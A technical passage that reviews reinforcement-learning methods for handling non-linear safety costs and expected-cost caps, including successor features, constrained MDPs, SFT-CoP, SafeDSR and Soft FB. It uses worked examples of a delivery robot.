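This version assumes that the reward is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Each function can have any shape, so the reward can include a penalty for exceeding a speed limit, but not a cost for being both fast and near a person. The agent learns how often it will be at each speed and how often it will be at each distance from a person, but not how often each speed and distance occur together. For yes-or-no features, a sum of separate functions is a linear function plus a constant, so this version would still send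 the robot through reception. The car experiment could not reveal this problem because its rewards were designed to be sums of this kind.

Joint bins solve this problem, but speed and distance with 11 bins each need 121 joint bins, three features need 1,331, and every further feature multiplies the number by 11. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda acknowledge this growth and also consider defining ξ directly over continuous features, but computing each action value then requires an integral that is generally intractable.

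The bins can distort even a rule about a single feature. Suppose the robot's speed ranges from 0 to 2 metres per second, so the 11 bin centres are 0.2 apart, and each step above 1.1 should cost 1. At 1.08, which is legal, the method assigns 0.6 of the step to the bin at 1.0 and 0.4 to the bin at 1.2, so the step costs 0.4. At 1.12, which is illegal, it assigns 0.4 to the bin at 1.0 and 0.6 to the bin at 1.2, so the step costs 0.6. The cost now rises steadily from 0 at 1.0 to 1 at 1.2 instead of jumping at 1.1, and three legal steps at 1.08 cost twice as much as one illegal step at 1.12.

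Narrower bins shorten the ramp, but the method can still assign almost any cost between 0 and 1 to a speed just over the limit. It is much more accurate for a cost that rises gradually from the limit. It represents such a cost exactly if the limit is on a bin centre, and with an error of at most 0.05 per step in this example if the limit is halfway between two centres. Designers who use bins therefore have good reason to put limits on bin centres and to prefer penalties that grow with the size of the violation.

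ξ is still an expectation, so we can use it to compute the average number of fast steps near people, but not to determine whether every run stays below a given number.

### How newer methods handle non-linear rewards

Most recent zero-shot methods still use the linear form, and *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes universal successor features as one of the most popular frameworks in the field. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) modifies TD-JEPA, a method that learns its own features, to make predicted rewards less blurred. If the information about a reward is spread thinly over all the features, the predicted reward is less concentrated around the goal and gives the agent less guidance. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* adds a penalty that pushes many entries of the learned features towards zero, which improved results on locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks.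 The penalty may make the predicted reward sharper, but that reward is still a weighted sum of the features.

*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) offers a justification for fitting a linear reward and then optimising it. If a system keeps only a linear summary of the reward, and the possible rewards are white noise, meaning that each state's reward varies independently of the others, then the optimal policy for the fitted reward is also the best on average. However, safety costs don't look much like white noise. They tend to be zero almost everywhere and large on a few rare combinations of features, so a policy that is best on average over random rewards may handle them badly.

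Another approach is to make the summary non-linear. Di Ventura and colleagues describe Functional Reward Encoding, which Frans and colleagues proposed in 2024. A neural network compresses a set of states and their rewards into a task vector, which is an input to a policy trained alongside the network. The training rewards include goals to reach, linear functions and the outputs of random neural networks. A new reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum, but how well the system handles a fast-and-near cost depends on whether the training rewards included anything like it.

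Di Ventura and colleagues also cover the Proto Successor Measure, a 2025 method that avoids fitting the reward to features. It learns a set of basis functions for successor measures and, given a reward, searches for the combination that collects the most reward. Thresholds and products in the reward therefore need no special treatment. The basis does limit which policies the agent can follow, so the agent can avoid a hazard only if the basis can represent a policy that avoids it.

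Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, made the most direct attack on linearity within the forward-backward representation (FB). Plain FB computes the whole task vector at once from a fixed set of features B(s). Their version splits the vector into blocks and computes them in order:

z₁ = E[ r(s) B₁(s) ], then z₂ = E[ r(s) B₂(s, z₁) ],

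and so on, with each block's features depending on the blocks before it. The first block gives a coarse description of the task, and later blocks can then use features suited to that kind of task. They call these features autoregressive.

If a building has 20 rooms and a rule against speeding in one of them, a fixed set of features might need 20 entries, one for speeding in each room. With autoregressive features, the first block could identify the room with a few numbers, and a single later feature could represent speeding in that room. With two blocks, the system can represent every reward of the form z₁·B₁(s) + z₂·B₂(s, z₁). These rewards form a curved surface in the space of all rewards, whereas the rewards that plain FB can represent form a flat one.

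Cetin and colleagues prove that in a finite world two blocks can approximate any continuous way of turning rewards into task vectors, provided a zero reward maps to zero. Their proof uses a first block with one entry for every state, so z₁ is the complete list of rewards. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a short vector is enough.

The first block is also still linear. A small penalty that is uncorrelated with B₁ has no influence on which features come next. The delivery reward may then steer the later blocks towards the recipient's end of the building, and those blocks might not cover a hazard near the depot.

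The gains in experiments were modest. Cetin and colleagues trained a simulated Jaco robot arm on exploratory data and tested it on reaching eight target positions. At the best vector length, 128, a better method for learning from fixed data more than doubled plain FB's score, and autoregressive features with four blocks added about another 15%. On four simulated walking and running bodies, with data from agents trained on a few tasks, autoregressive features slightly improved performance on tasks absent from that data for every body except the humanoid. On standard locomotion benchmarks, they raised the total score from 696 to 720, which was within the margin of error.

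They found this surprising because the new encoding can in theory express much more, and they suggest that limited exploration data or the simplicity of the environments may matter more than expressivity. That explanation is reasonable for reaching and running, where an imprecise reward still favors the right behavior. The results are weaker evidence about penalties on rare combinations of features, because none of these tasks included one. The clearest gain came on the arm task, which needs spatial precision, and a sharp safety limit is probably more like that task than like running.

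The new encoding also makes costs harder to handle separately. In plain FB, the code for r − λc is the code for r minus λ times the code for c, so a designer can change λ with one subtraction. The designer can compute the delivery policy's expected cost just as easily, by multiplying the policy's F by the cost's task vector. Cetin and colleagues point out that with autoregressive features this product is valid only for the reward the policy was built for. The designer can still recover the expected cost by averaging the cost against the policy's own features B(s, z), but this takes a new pass over the data for every policy, and training may have tuned those features more to deliveries than to hazards. Each change of λ also requires encoding the combined reward again.

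## Caps on expected total cost

Successor features can fail on a very common kind of rule, even after designers have added enough features to write the safety cost as a weighted sum of them. These rules cap the expected total harm instead of setting a fixed penalty for each instance of it. For example, a rule might allow the delivery robot an average of one step near a person per delivery.

### A budget instead of a price

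The usual model for such a rule is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It is an ordinary Markov decision process in which each transition has a cost c as well as a reward r, and in which the expected total cost has a cap b. Let V_r^π(s₀) be the expected discounted sum of rewards when the robot starts in state s₀ and follows policy π, and let V_c^π(s₀) be the same sum for costs. The problem is to

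maximise V_r^π(s₀) over all policies π, subject to V_c^π(s₀) ≤ b.

If there are several kinds of harm, each can have its own cost and its own cap.

When c = φ·w_c, the expected cost of a stored policy is its successor features times w_c, so the robot can check every policy in its library against a new cap without taking a step in the environment. Choosing actions is harder, because generalized policy improvement (GPI) maximises a single number, so the designers have to convert the cap into a penalty weight λ. But the penalty subtracts λ for every unit of expected cost, whereas a cap of b allows the first b units without penalty and forbids any more, whatever the reward.

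### When no price gives the right answer

Suppose the robot can deliver by two routes and the cap is 2. Route A has a total reward of 10 and a total cost of 4, and route B has a total reward of 4 and a total cost of 0. With penalty weight λ, route A scores 10 − 4λ and route B scores 4.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Robot's choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 4 | A every time | 4 |
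| 1.4 | 4.4 | 4 | A every time | 4 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 4 | Tie | Anything from 0 to 4 |
| 1.6 | 3.6 | 4 | B every time | 0 |

The best solution is to take each route on half of the runs, which gives an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 2. No value of λ makes this mixture the only optimum. If λ is below 1.5, the robot always takes route A, and its expected cost is twice the budget. Above 1.5, it always takes the other route, which has no cost but earns 3 points less than the equal mixture. At 1.5, all mixtures tie, including taking route A every time.

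The standard theory of CMDPs does identify 1.5 as the right price. It uses the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = V_r^π − λ(V_c^π − b),

which is the penalised value plus a constant, λb. For each λ, take the policy with the highest Lagrangian, then look for the λ at which this highest value is smallest. Here the highest value is the larger of 10 − 2λ and 4 + 2λ, and it is smallest at λ = 1.5, where it equals 7. This matches the best reward achievable under the cap, a property called strong duality. The right price therefore reveals how much reward is available, but not which policy earns it.

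The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why. With a single reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal. If every deterministic policy in a CMDP falls short of the constrained optimum, then maximising r − λc can return one of them, whatever the value of λ. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) similarly concludes that a fixed reward on states and actions cannot express a broader class of problems that includes CMDPs.

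Designers may not want a robot that randomises. The blog post concedes that randomisation is hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where people expect to be able to explain what the system did. But ruling it out lowers the reward from 7 to 4 in this example, and even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of caps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. The mixture also satisfies the cap only on average, and half of its runs have a cost of 4. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that a budget on expected cost guarantees nothing about an individual run.

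Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to get the mixture without a coin. Their agent learns a policy for every λ in advance and then keeps adjusting λ while it works. For the robot, the adjustment after each delivery would be

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (cost of the delivery − b)),

where η is a step size. With η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the robot takes route A for its first eight deliveries, and λ rises by 0.2 each time to 1.6. It then takes route B, which lowers λ to 1.4, then A again, and alternates from then on. Its average cost over the first 100 deliveries is 2.16 and its average reward is 7.24, and these averages approach 2 and 7 as the deliveries continue.

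Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost meets the cap with probability 1 if some policy keeps its average cost strictly below the cap. The reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible, where B is the largest gap between cost and cap. Here, that shortfall is at most 0.2. They tested the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The guarantee holds only while λ keeps changing. If the designers freeze λ, the robot goes back to taking the same route every time.

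Universal successor features suit this scheme in principle, because they provide a policy for any weights, and changing λ only changes the weight vector w_r − λw_c. With plain GPI and a fixed λ, the robot takes A or B.

### How GPI can break a cap that every stored policy meets

A cap can also fail without randomisation. Suppose the robot crosses a workshop and then a kitchen, each with a risky shortcut, and there is no discounting. Delivery is worth 4, each shortcut saves time worth 3 and has a cost of 1, and the cap is 1. The robot has two stored policies. The workshop policy takes only the workshop shortcut, and the kitchen policy takes only the kitchen shortcut. Each earns 7 at a cost of 1, so both meet the cap.

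The table gives the total reward still to come if the robot takes the named action once and then follows the named policy, with the total cost in brackets.

| Place | Action | Then workshop policy | Then kitchen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Shortcut | 7 (1) | 10 (2) |
| Workshop | Safe path | 4 (0) | 7 (1) |
| Kitchen | Shortcut | 7 (1) | 7 (1) |
| Kitchen | Safe path | 4 (0) | 4 (0) |

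GPI on reward picks the shortcut in the workshop because of the 10, and then the shortcut in the kitchen because 7 is more than 4. The robot earns 10 at a cost of 2, which is twice the cap, although neither stored policy ever exceeded the cap.

Successor features predicted the cost of 2 correctly, so the robot could discard any entry whose predicted cost is above the cap. That would remove the 10. However, the remaining entries for the workshop include a shortcut with a reward of 7 and a cost of 1, tied for best. If the robot takes it, the kitchen shortcut again has a predicted cost of 1 and passes the filter. The filter works only if the robot also tracks its remaining budget.

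Penalizing the cost with a weight λ doesn't help here either. Each shortcut is then worth 3 − λ, so the robot takes both when λ is below 3 and neither when λ is above 3.

The GPI theorem still holds throughout. Applied to r − λc with exact values, it guarantees that the new policy π satisfies

V_r^π − λV_c^π ≥ V_r^πᵢ − λV_c^πᵢ

for every stored policy πᵢ. At λ = 1, the left side is 10 − 2 = 8 and the right side is 7 − 1 = 6. GPI protects this combined value, and the robot can raise it by incurring more cost as long as it gains enough reward. Rearranging the inequality shows how much more:

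V_c^π − V_c^πᵢ ≤ (V_r^π − V_r^πᵢ)/λ.

With a reward gain of 3 and λ = 1, the extra cost could be as high as 3. A larger λ lowers this limit, but it also makes the robot give up reward it could have earned within the cap.

The word "safe" can obscure the difference. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* defines a rule for combining policies as safe if the resulting policy never has a lower value than the best stored policy, and by that definition taking both shortcuts is safe.

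### SFT-CoP

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, adapted GPI to CMDPs. Their method, SFT-CoP (Successor Feature Transfer for Constrained Policies), assumes that each task has reward weights w_r and cost weights w_c on the same features. The stored policies are ones the agent learned on source CMDPs. On a new task, the agent chooses

π(s) ∈ argmax over a of [ max over i of ( Q_r^πᵢ(s, a) − λ̃Q_c^πᵢ(s, a) ) ],

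where λ̃ is its estimate of the right price. Feng and colleagues write safety as a utility that must stay above a floor τ, so their formula has a plus sign. Treating the utility as minus the cost and τ as −b gives the version here.

Since both values come from the same successor features, the expression inside the brackets is ψ^πᵢ(s, a)·(w_r − λ̃w_c). SFT-CoP is therefore ordinary GPI with the weights w_r − λ̃w_c, plus a way to choose λ̃.

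Proposition 1 in the paper bounds the loss from this rule. Let λ* be the ideal price for the new task and λᵢ* the ideal price for source task i. Let φ_max be the length of the longest feature vector, and let ε bound the error in the stored reward and cost values. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, and with Q(λ) standing for Q_r − λ(Q_c − b), the bound is

Q*(λ*) − Q^π(λ̃) ≤ min over i of { 2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max‖w_r − w_r,i‖ + φ_max‖λ*w_c − λᵢ*w_c,i‖ + |λ* − λ̃| + ε(1 + λ̃) ) + 2b|λ* − λᵢ*| }.

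The term containing w_r − w_r,i measures how far the new task's rewards are from those of source task i, as in the theorem without constraints.

The term with λ*w_c − λᵢ*w_c,i measures the difference between the two tasks' cost weights after each is scaled by its multiplier λ. This difference can be large even when the tasks have identical hazards, if one offers much more reward for taking risks, because enforcing its cap then requires a larger multiplier. If the cost weights have length 1, φ_max = 1 and the optimal multipliers are 3 and 1, this term alone adds 400 to the bound at γ = 0.99.

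The term |λ* − λ̃| is the error in the estimated Lagrange multiplier. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound, although adding 10 is enough for the proof.

The stored values contribute ε(1 + λ̃) because an error in a cost value is scaled by the Lagrange multiplier. A strict cap raises the multiplier, which makes the method more sensitive to badly learned costs. The last term, 2b|λ* − λᵢ*|, comes from the constant λb in the Lagrangian and is zero when the two tasks have the same optimal multiplier.

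### Estimating the price from stored policies

Finding λ* exactly would require solving the new task, which would defeat the purpose of transfer. Feng and colleagues instead search for the multiplier that would be optimal if the robot could use only its stored policies and random mixtures of them. They include the mixtures so that strong duality holds.

The search alternates between two steps. For the current λ, it finds the stored policy πᵢ with the highest Lagrangian, V_r^πᵢ − λ(V_c^πᵢ − b). As λ changes slightly, this highest value changes at a rate of b − V_c^πᵢ. Moving λ downhill with step size η therefore gives

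λ ← max(0, λ − η(b − V_c^πᵢ)) = max(0, λ + η(V_c^πᵢ − b)).

The multiplier λ rises when the chosen policy's expected total cost is over the cap and falls when it is under. With routes A and B in the library, λ rises from 0 and settles at 1.5 as the step size shrinks. Feng and colleagues prove convergence for step sizes that shrink to zero slowly enough, and show that the estimate remains consistent when the agent has to estimate the policy values from sampled runs. The search itself takes no steps in the environment.

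The update in their paper uses the reward value V_r where it should use the constraint value, and the same error appears in the algorithm and the proof. With the printed formula, λ would stay at 0 in the two-route example, because both rewards are above the floor of −2. The experiments presumably used the correct version, since the estimated values of λ gave different results from λ = 0.

The method can converge without finding λ*. In the workshop and kitchen, both stored policies cost exactly 1, so V_c − b is 0 and λ stays at its starting value of 0. The robot then ignores cost and takes both shortcuts. Loosening the cap to 1.1 doesn't change this, because the stored policies are then under the cap and the update pushes λ towards 0. The ideal λ is 3 for both caps. The search uses only the cost of following a single stored policy throughout, whereas GPI switches between them.

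The best λ also depends on the state, so Feng and colleagues repeat the search during a run, but only at intervals if neighbouring states have similar values. In the kitchen example, however, the repeated search still compares future cost with the full cap of 1. It ignores the shortcut the robot has already used, so λ stays at 0.

### Experiments

Feng and colleagues tested SFT-CoP in three simulated environments, averaging over 10 runs in each.

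| | Four-Room | Reacher | SafetyGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Moves on a 13 × 13 grid | Two-joint arm | Mobile robot with simulated lidar |
| What changes between tasks | Values of three types of object | Target position | Rewards for two buttons |
| Hazard | Traps, cost 0.1 | Six round regions, cost 0.1 | Two traps, cost 1 on entry |
| Training tasks | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| Steps per task | 20,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
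| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Cap | 0.000005 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

They compared it with four other methods. SFQL subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1, then applies GPI. RaSFQL penalises variance in returns. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) and primal-dual Q-learning learn to meet a cap on each task without transfer.

SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures, meaning visits to traps or unsafe regions, and it earned more reward as it worked through the tasks. The methods without transfer did poorly in the steps available. This mostly reflects slower learning, since CPO did learn a safe policy on Reacher after about 350,000 steps. CPO may also be a weak baseline. *Physical AI* reports that methods with an adjustable λ kept to cost limits more consistently than CPO in Safety Gym, the benchmark suite from which Feng and colleagues adapted their third environment.

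All the agents explored by taking some random actions, so they could not avoid every failure. When the researchers switched off random actions after task 64 in Four-Room, SFT-CoP's failures almost stopped. In another test, they kept the estimated Lagrange multiplier but removed GPI. Failures stayed at a similar level and reward fell, which suggests that the multiplier provides most of the safety and GPI most of the reward.

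To test whether the estimate of λ matters, Feng and colleagues ran Four-Room with λ fixed at 0, with λ fixed at 1, and with SFT-CoP's estimate updated at three frequencies. All three versions with an estimated λ had fewer failures than either version with a fixed λ, but updating the estimate less often led to more failures.

A fixed penalty weight of 1 is easy to beat in these environments because the penalty is small relative to the rewards. In Four-Room, a trap subtracts only 0.1, while an object can be worth up to 1. In SafetyGym, one button is inside a trap and is worth 4, 1, 5 or 3 depending on the task, so pressing it still gains the robot 3, 0, 4 or 2 before discounting. The comparison included no larger fixed weight, such as 10 or 100. The caps in both environments are also so close to zero that they are nearly bans, which a high fixed weight might enforce perfectly well. A further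 Four-Room test with several caps is better evidence that SFT-CoP can handle a cap that allows some cost. Tighter caps produced fewer failures, and the predicted costs moved in line with the caps.

### From the Lagrangian to the size of a violation

Proposition 1 limits the loss in the Lagrangian, but a safety engineer wants to know how far the robot might exceed its cap. Let D be the right-hand side of the bound, and let V_r* be the best reward under the cap. By strong duality, the ideal policy's Lagrangian at the start is V_r*, so for any λ̃ above 0 the bound implies

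V_c^π − b ≤ (V_r^π − V_r* + D)/λ̃.

If D = 20, λ̃ = 2 and the robot earns exactly V_r*, its expected cost could be 10 above the cap. If it earns more than V_r*, the excess could be larger. At λ̃ = 0, the bound does not limit cost. In the workshop and kitchen, the ideal policy earns 7 and the robot earns 10, so the loss is −3 and the bound holds easily, even though the robot's cost is twice the cap.

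The method also needs some mixture of stored policies to meet the cap. If the library holds only route A, λ rises with every update for as long as the search runs. The robot then chooses actions almost entirely by their cost. The method fails cautiously, but the convergence proof no longer applies, and a large λ does not guarantee that the stored policies contain the parts of a safe route.

The search uses mixtures to find λ, but the robot then takes the action with the highest score, so it doesn't execute a suitable mixture even when one exists. With routes A and B, the search can find the correct λ of 1.5 and the robot can still take route A on every run. Feng and colleagues leave open how to learn a stochastic policy with a similar guarantee.

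They also leave continuous actions for later work because the rule has to compare every action. For Reacher, they reduced each of the arm's two controls to three settings, giving nine actions. Coarse actions can matter for safety if avoiding a hazard takes a finer movement than they allow.

### Harm that comes late

CMDPs usually discount costs as well as rewards, which is mathematically convenient but makes late harm count for very little. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, of a collision at the start. A cap of 1 therefore allows either one certain collision at the start or a collision on every step from step 459 onwards.

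The Reacher experiment has a lower discount factor, so the effect is stronger. If each step inside an unsafe region costs 0.1, the arm could enter at step 22, stay until the end of the 500-step episode, and still be within the cap of 0.1. The reward can favour this behaviour, because half of the target positions are at the centre of an unsafe region. Repeating the search for λ during the run partly offsets the problem, because each new search discounts from the current state, so harm that was once distant now counts in full.

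Other formulations do not discount the cost. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cap the long-run average cost per step, so a late collision counts as much as an early one. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) discounts rewards but caps the undiscounted sum of costs over a run of fixed length.

Successor features can predict an undiscounted cost over a run of fixed length, but the designers can't simply insert it into the GPI rule. The combined objective becomes

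Σ γᵗr_t − λ Σ c_t = Σ γᵗ( r_t − (λ/γᵗ)c_t ),

so the price of harm, relative to reward, has to rise by a factor of 1/γ on every step. At γ = 0.99, it is about 152 times higher at step 500 than at the start. The task weights are then no longer the same on every step, and the usual derivation of successor features depends on fixed weights. The designers could use the same discount factor for both sums and set it very close to 1, but 2/(1 − γ) then makes the error bounds much looser.

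### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observed that most research on successor features studies transfer between reward functions, not between other task conditions. Some recent research on constrained transfer changes the dynamics and keeps the reward and cost the same. *SPiDR* (2025), for example, trains an agent in a simulator and requires it to meet a cost cap on a real system it has never interacted with.

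*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) presents SafeDSR, which is closer to SFT-CoP. SafeDSR learns features, successor features, reward weights and cost weights, and picks the action with the highest Q_r − λQ_c. After each episode, it raises λ if the cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under. This update correctly uses the constraint value. When hazards move, the agent can refit just the cost weights by regression. It then re-evaluates its one policy under the new costs and acts greedily on the result. It doesn't use GPI to combine old behaviours because it has no library of policies.

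Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR on a simulated floor with one, two or three rooms and a limit of 5 steps in hazardous cells. They counted an episode as a success only if the agent reached the goal within the limit on that run, which is stricter than staying within it on average. In one room, SafeDSR succeeded about 70% of the time, while the best of the other methods exceeded 80%. SafeDSR exceeded 60% in two rooms and 30% in three, where none of the other methods found safe routes consistently. The researchers tuned SafeDSR but left most of the other methods on default settings, and they suspect that SafeDSR's high rate of random exploration explains part of its lead.

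Girstl and colleagues then changed the shape of the hazardous area. In the hardest case, they swapped most of the safe and hazardous cells, so the agent had to walk through places it had learned to avoid. Refitting only the reward and cost weights generally improved its routes. Training the whole system further tended to help if the features had already been exposed to random observations from the entire floor, but without that exposure it sometimes made things worse. They suggest that the features were poor in areas the old costs had kept the agent out of.

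SafeDSR also chooses a single best action at each step, apart from random exploration, so it can mix routes only as λ changes between episodes. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (Li, Rozada and Ribeiro, 2026) instead searches among stochastic policies at test time for one that meets constraints absent from training.

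## Requirements on the overall pattern of visits

A cap limits the total of one kind of harm, but other requirements concern how a robot's visits are spread across locations. A building's managers may want wear shared evenly between floors, and a safety engineer may want the robot to go where a trusted demonstrator went. In both cases, how much one more visit matters depends on all the other visits.

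A requirement on the overall pattern of visits can be computed from the successor measure M^π, which records how much discounted time policy π spends in each state and, if needed, on each action. An ordinary reward gives a weighted sum of the entries of M^π, whereas a general utility can be any differentiable function f(M^π). One example is entropy, −Σ M log M, which is highest when visits are spread evenly. Another is the negative Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a demonstrator's pattern M_E, −Σ M log(M/M_E), which reaches its maximum of zero only when the two patterns match.

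### Two floors and no right price

Suppose the delivery robot can cross the building on floor 1 or floor 2, and takes floor 1 with probability p on each run. Wear on a floor grows with the square of its traffic, so total wear is p² + (1 − p)². Total wear is 1 if the robot always uses the same floor and reaches its minimum of 0.5 if the robot splits its runs evenly.

Now give each crossing a fixed reward, r₁ on floor 1 and r₂ on floor 2. The expected reward is

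p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂ = r₂ + p(r₁ − r₂),

a straight line in p. If r₁ is larger, the best choice is p = 1. If r₂ is larger, it is p = 0. If they are equal, every split earns the same, including never using floor 2. No pair of rewards makes the even split the only optimum, just as no penalty weight singled out the best mixture of two routes under a cap.

With one feature per floor, a policy's successor features are (p, 1 − p), and the designers can still compute its wear exactly from them. But a library with one policy per floor contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), and generalized policy improvement (GPI) picks a single action, so it returns one of these. The proof behind GPI also fails, because it adds the reward so far to the value of what follows, and here the value of later visits depends on earlier ones.

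Zahavy and colleagues reach the even split by repeatedly changing the reward. In each round, they set the penalty for a visit to the slope of f at the average pattern so far, then find the best policy for those penalties. After one run on floor 1, the penalties are 2 for floor 1 and 0 for floor 2, so the robot takes floor 2. The penalties are then equal, and whichever floor it takes next gets the higher penalty. The average of the policies converges to the optimum, and with suitable learning algorithms the error after K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. However, every new requirement needs its own loop, and the result is a mixture of policies instead of a single one.

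A requirement that holds on average may also not hold on each run. If a robot tosses a coin before every run to choose a floor, its expected pattern is even, but each run wears only one floor. Over n runs, its expected wear is 0.5 + 0.5/n, which is 1 for a single run and 0.505 for a hundred. Averaging over runs is acceptable for carpet wear, but not for a rule that the robot should resemble its demonstrator every time. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) show that when only n runs count, the loss from optimising the expected pattern is at most proportional to 1/√n. They warn that doing so could lead to unsafe behaviour when a robot trained in a simulator has to perform on a single real run.

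### How Soft FB gets random policies

Soft FB, introduced in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026), avoids the loop. It modifies the forward-backward representation (FB) so that one round of training without rewards also covers general utilities.

Ordinary FB learns a policy for each task vector z, which picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. Bagatella and colleagues show how this can fail in a world with one state and two actions. Let B be the identity matrix, so that z is the list of the two rewards, and let the policy take action 0 if z₀ > z₁ and action 1 otherwise. This satisfies every condition FB imposes and is optimal for every reward. But if the objective is the entropy of the visits to the two actions, all of these policies score 0, while choosing uniformly at random scores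 log 2, or about 0.69. FB could choose at random when z₀ = z₁, but its conditions don't require it.

Soft FB adds a bonus for randomness. The value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)·z + (expected discounted entropy of the policy's choices),

and the policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), instead of always taking the best one. In the two-floor example with equal rewards, the objective is now a constant plus −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is a curve with a single peak at p = 0.5, so the even split is the unique optimum.

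Other splits also work. To get 70% on floor 1, the rewards can be log 0.7 and log 0.3, or about −0.36 and −1.20. With the entropy bonus, a 70/30 split then scores 0 and any other split scores less. Bagatella and colleagues generalize this to any policy π that gives every action some probability in every state, by setting the reward to log π(a|s). The objective then equals minus the discounted KL divergence from π, so π is the best policy. An ideal Soft FB therefore contains every such policy.

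Policies become deterministic only as the length of z approaches infinity, which would make z impossible to search. Bagatella and colleagues therefore rescale z to z/(‖z‖ + 1), which lies inside a ball of radius 1. The centre of the ball represents uniformly random actions, the surface represents the deterministic policies of ordinary FB, and the direction from the centre encodes the reward.

Training uses the usual FB loss on a fixed dataset, plus one extra network that predicts future entropy. When a new utility arrives, the method

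- draws 1,024 random task vectors from the ball,
- estimates the visit pattern of each one's policy by sampling from a learned model,
- computes f on each set of samples, and
- runs the policy with the highest score.

The designers can build the learned model from F and B, whose product determines how to reweight the training data. Alternatively, they can train a separate generative model of the visits, which takes more computation but is usually more accurate.

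### What Theorem 4.2 guarantees

Theorem 4.2 in the paper assumes that F and B reproduce every policy's successor measure exactly and that every policy follows the exponential rule exactly. Then for any differentiable utility f and any ε > 0, there is a task vector z′ with

max over π of f(M^π) − f(M^π_z′) < ε.

To prove it, Bagatella and colleagues take the best policy and replace a fraction α of its choices with uniformly random ones. The resulting policy gives every action some probability, so Soft FB contains it. Its visit pattern differs from the best policy's by at most 2α/(1 − γ), and since f is continuous, a small enough α brings its utility within ε of the best policy's. At γ = 0.99, α may have to be very small, because with 1% random actions the bound is already 2, the largest possible difference between two visit patterns.

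This proves that the family contains a good policy, but not that the search will find it, as Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments z has 50 entries, and 1,024 points cover a 50-dimensional ball very thinly. If the draws are uniform over its volume, as the paper describes, only about 5 lie within 0.9 of the centre, so nearly all the candidates are close to the deterministic end.

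The exactness assumption also fails in practice. Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that retrieving every stochastic policy would require infinitely long task vectors and more flexible policy networks, so a real system retrieves only some of them.

There is a further gap for safety because a hard cap is not a differentiable function. If the best policy is exactly at its cap, adding a little randomness may push it over, however small α is. Every policy inside the ball also gives some probability to every action in every state, including actions the designers wanted to forbid.

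### What the experiments tested

In the simplest test environment, the agent's only real decision is which point on a plane to move to and stay at. Bagatella and colleagues tried seven objectives, with scores averaged over three training runs and scaled so that 1 is roughly the best possible. "Separate model" means that the search used the generative model of visits.

| Objective | FB | FB, separate model | Soft FB | Soft FB, separate model |
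|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Reach a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Match a deterministic demonstrator | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Match a random demonstrator | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Spread visits widely | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Reach a goal, but under 90% of the time | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Balance time at and away from a goal | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

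Soft FB helps most where the best policy has to be random. The last two columns differ only in the model used in the search, so comparing them also shows that having a good policy available is different from finding it. When the goal was to spread visits, the rank correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.01 with F and B alone, so the estimates were almost useless for choosing a policy. With the separate model, the correlation was 1.00.

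The 90% limit is the closest thing in the table to a safety constraint, but it caps time spent at the goal and involves no hazard. The score of 0.65 also has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.52.

Bagatella and colleagues then tested Soft FB in four standard simulated domains: a walker, a cheetah, a quadruped and a maze. On ordinary rewards, Soft FB with little entropy matched FB, and on the quadruped it did slightly better. On imitation, Soft FB greatly reduced the divergence from a noisy demonstrator's pattern of states and actions, from 9.92 to 0.76 for the quadruped and from 9.40 to 1.48 for the walker. The improvement was modest when they compared only the states visited, where the figures fell from 5.44 to 4.64 and from 5.35 to 5.25. A safety engineer would often care more about this second comparison, because it measures where the robot goes.

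These figures may be unreliable. A divergence over states and actions can never be smaller than the divergence over states alone, so a quadruped policy that truly scored 0.76 on the first measure would score 0.76 or less on the second. Yet the policy that the search chose for matching states scored 4.64. Either the search missed a far better policy or, as seems more likely, the estimates are inaccurate, since they rely on distances between neighbouring samples in high-dimensional spaces. The estimates may still rank the methods correctly.

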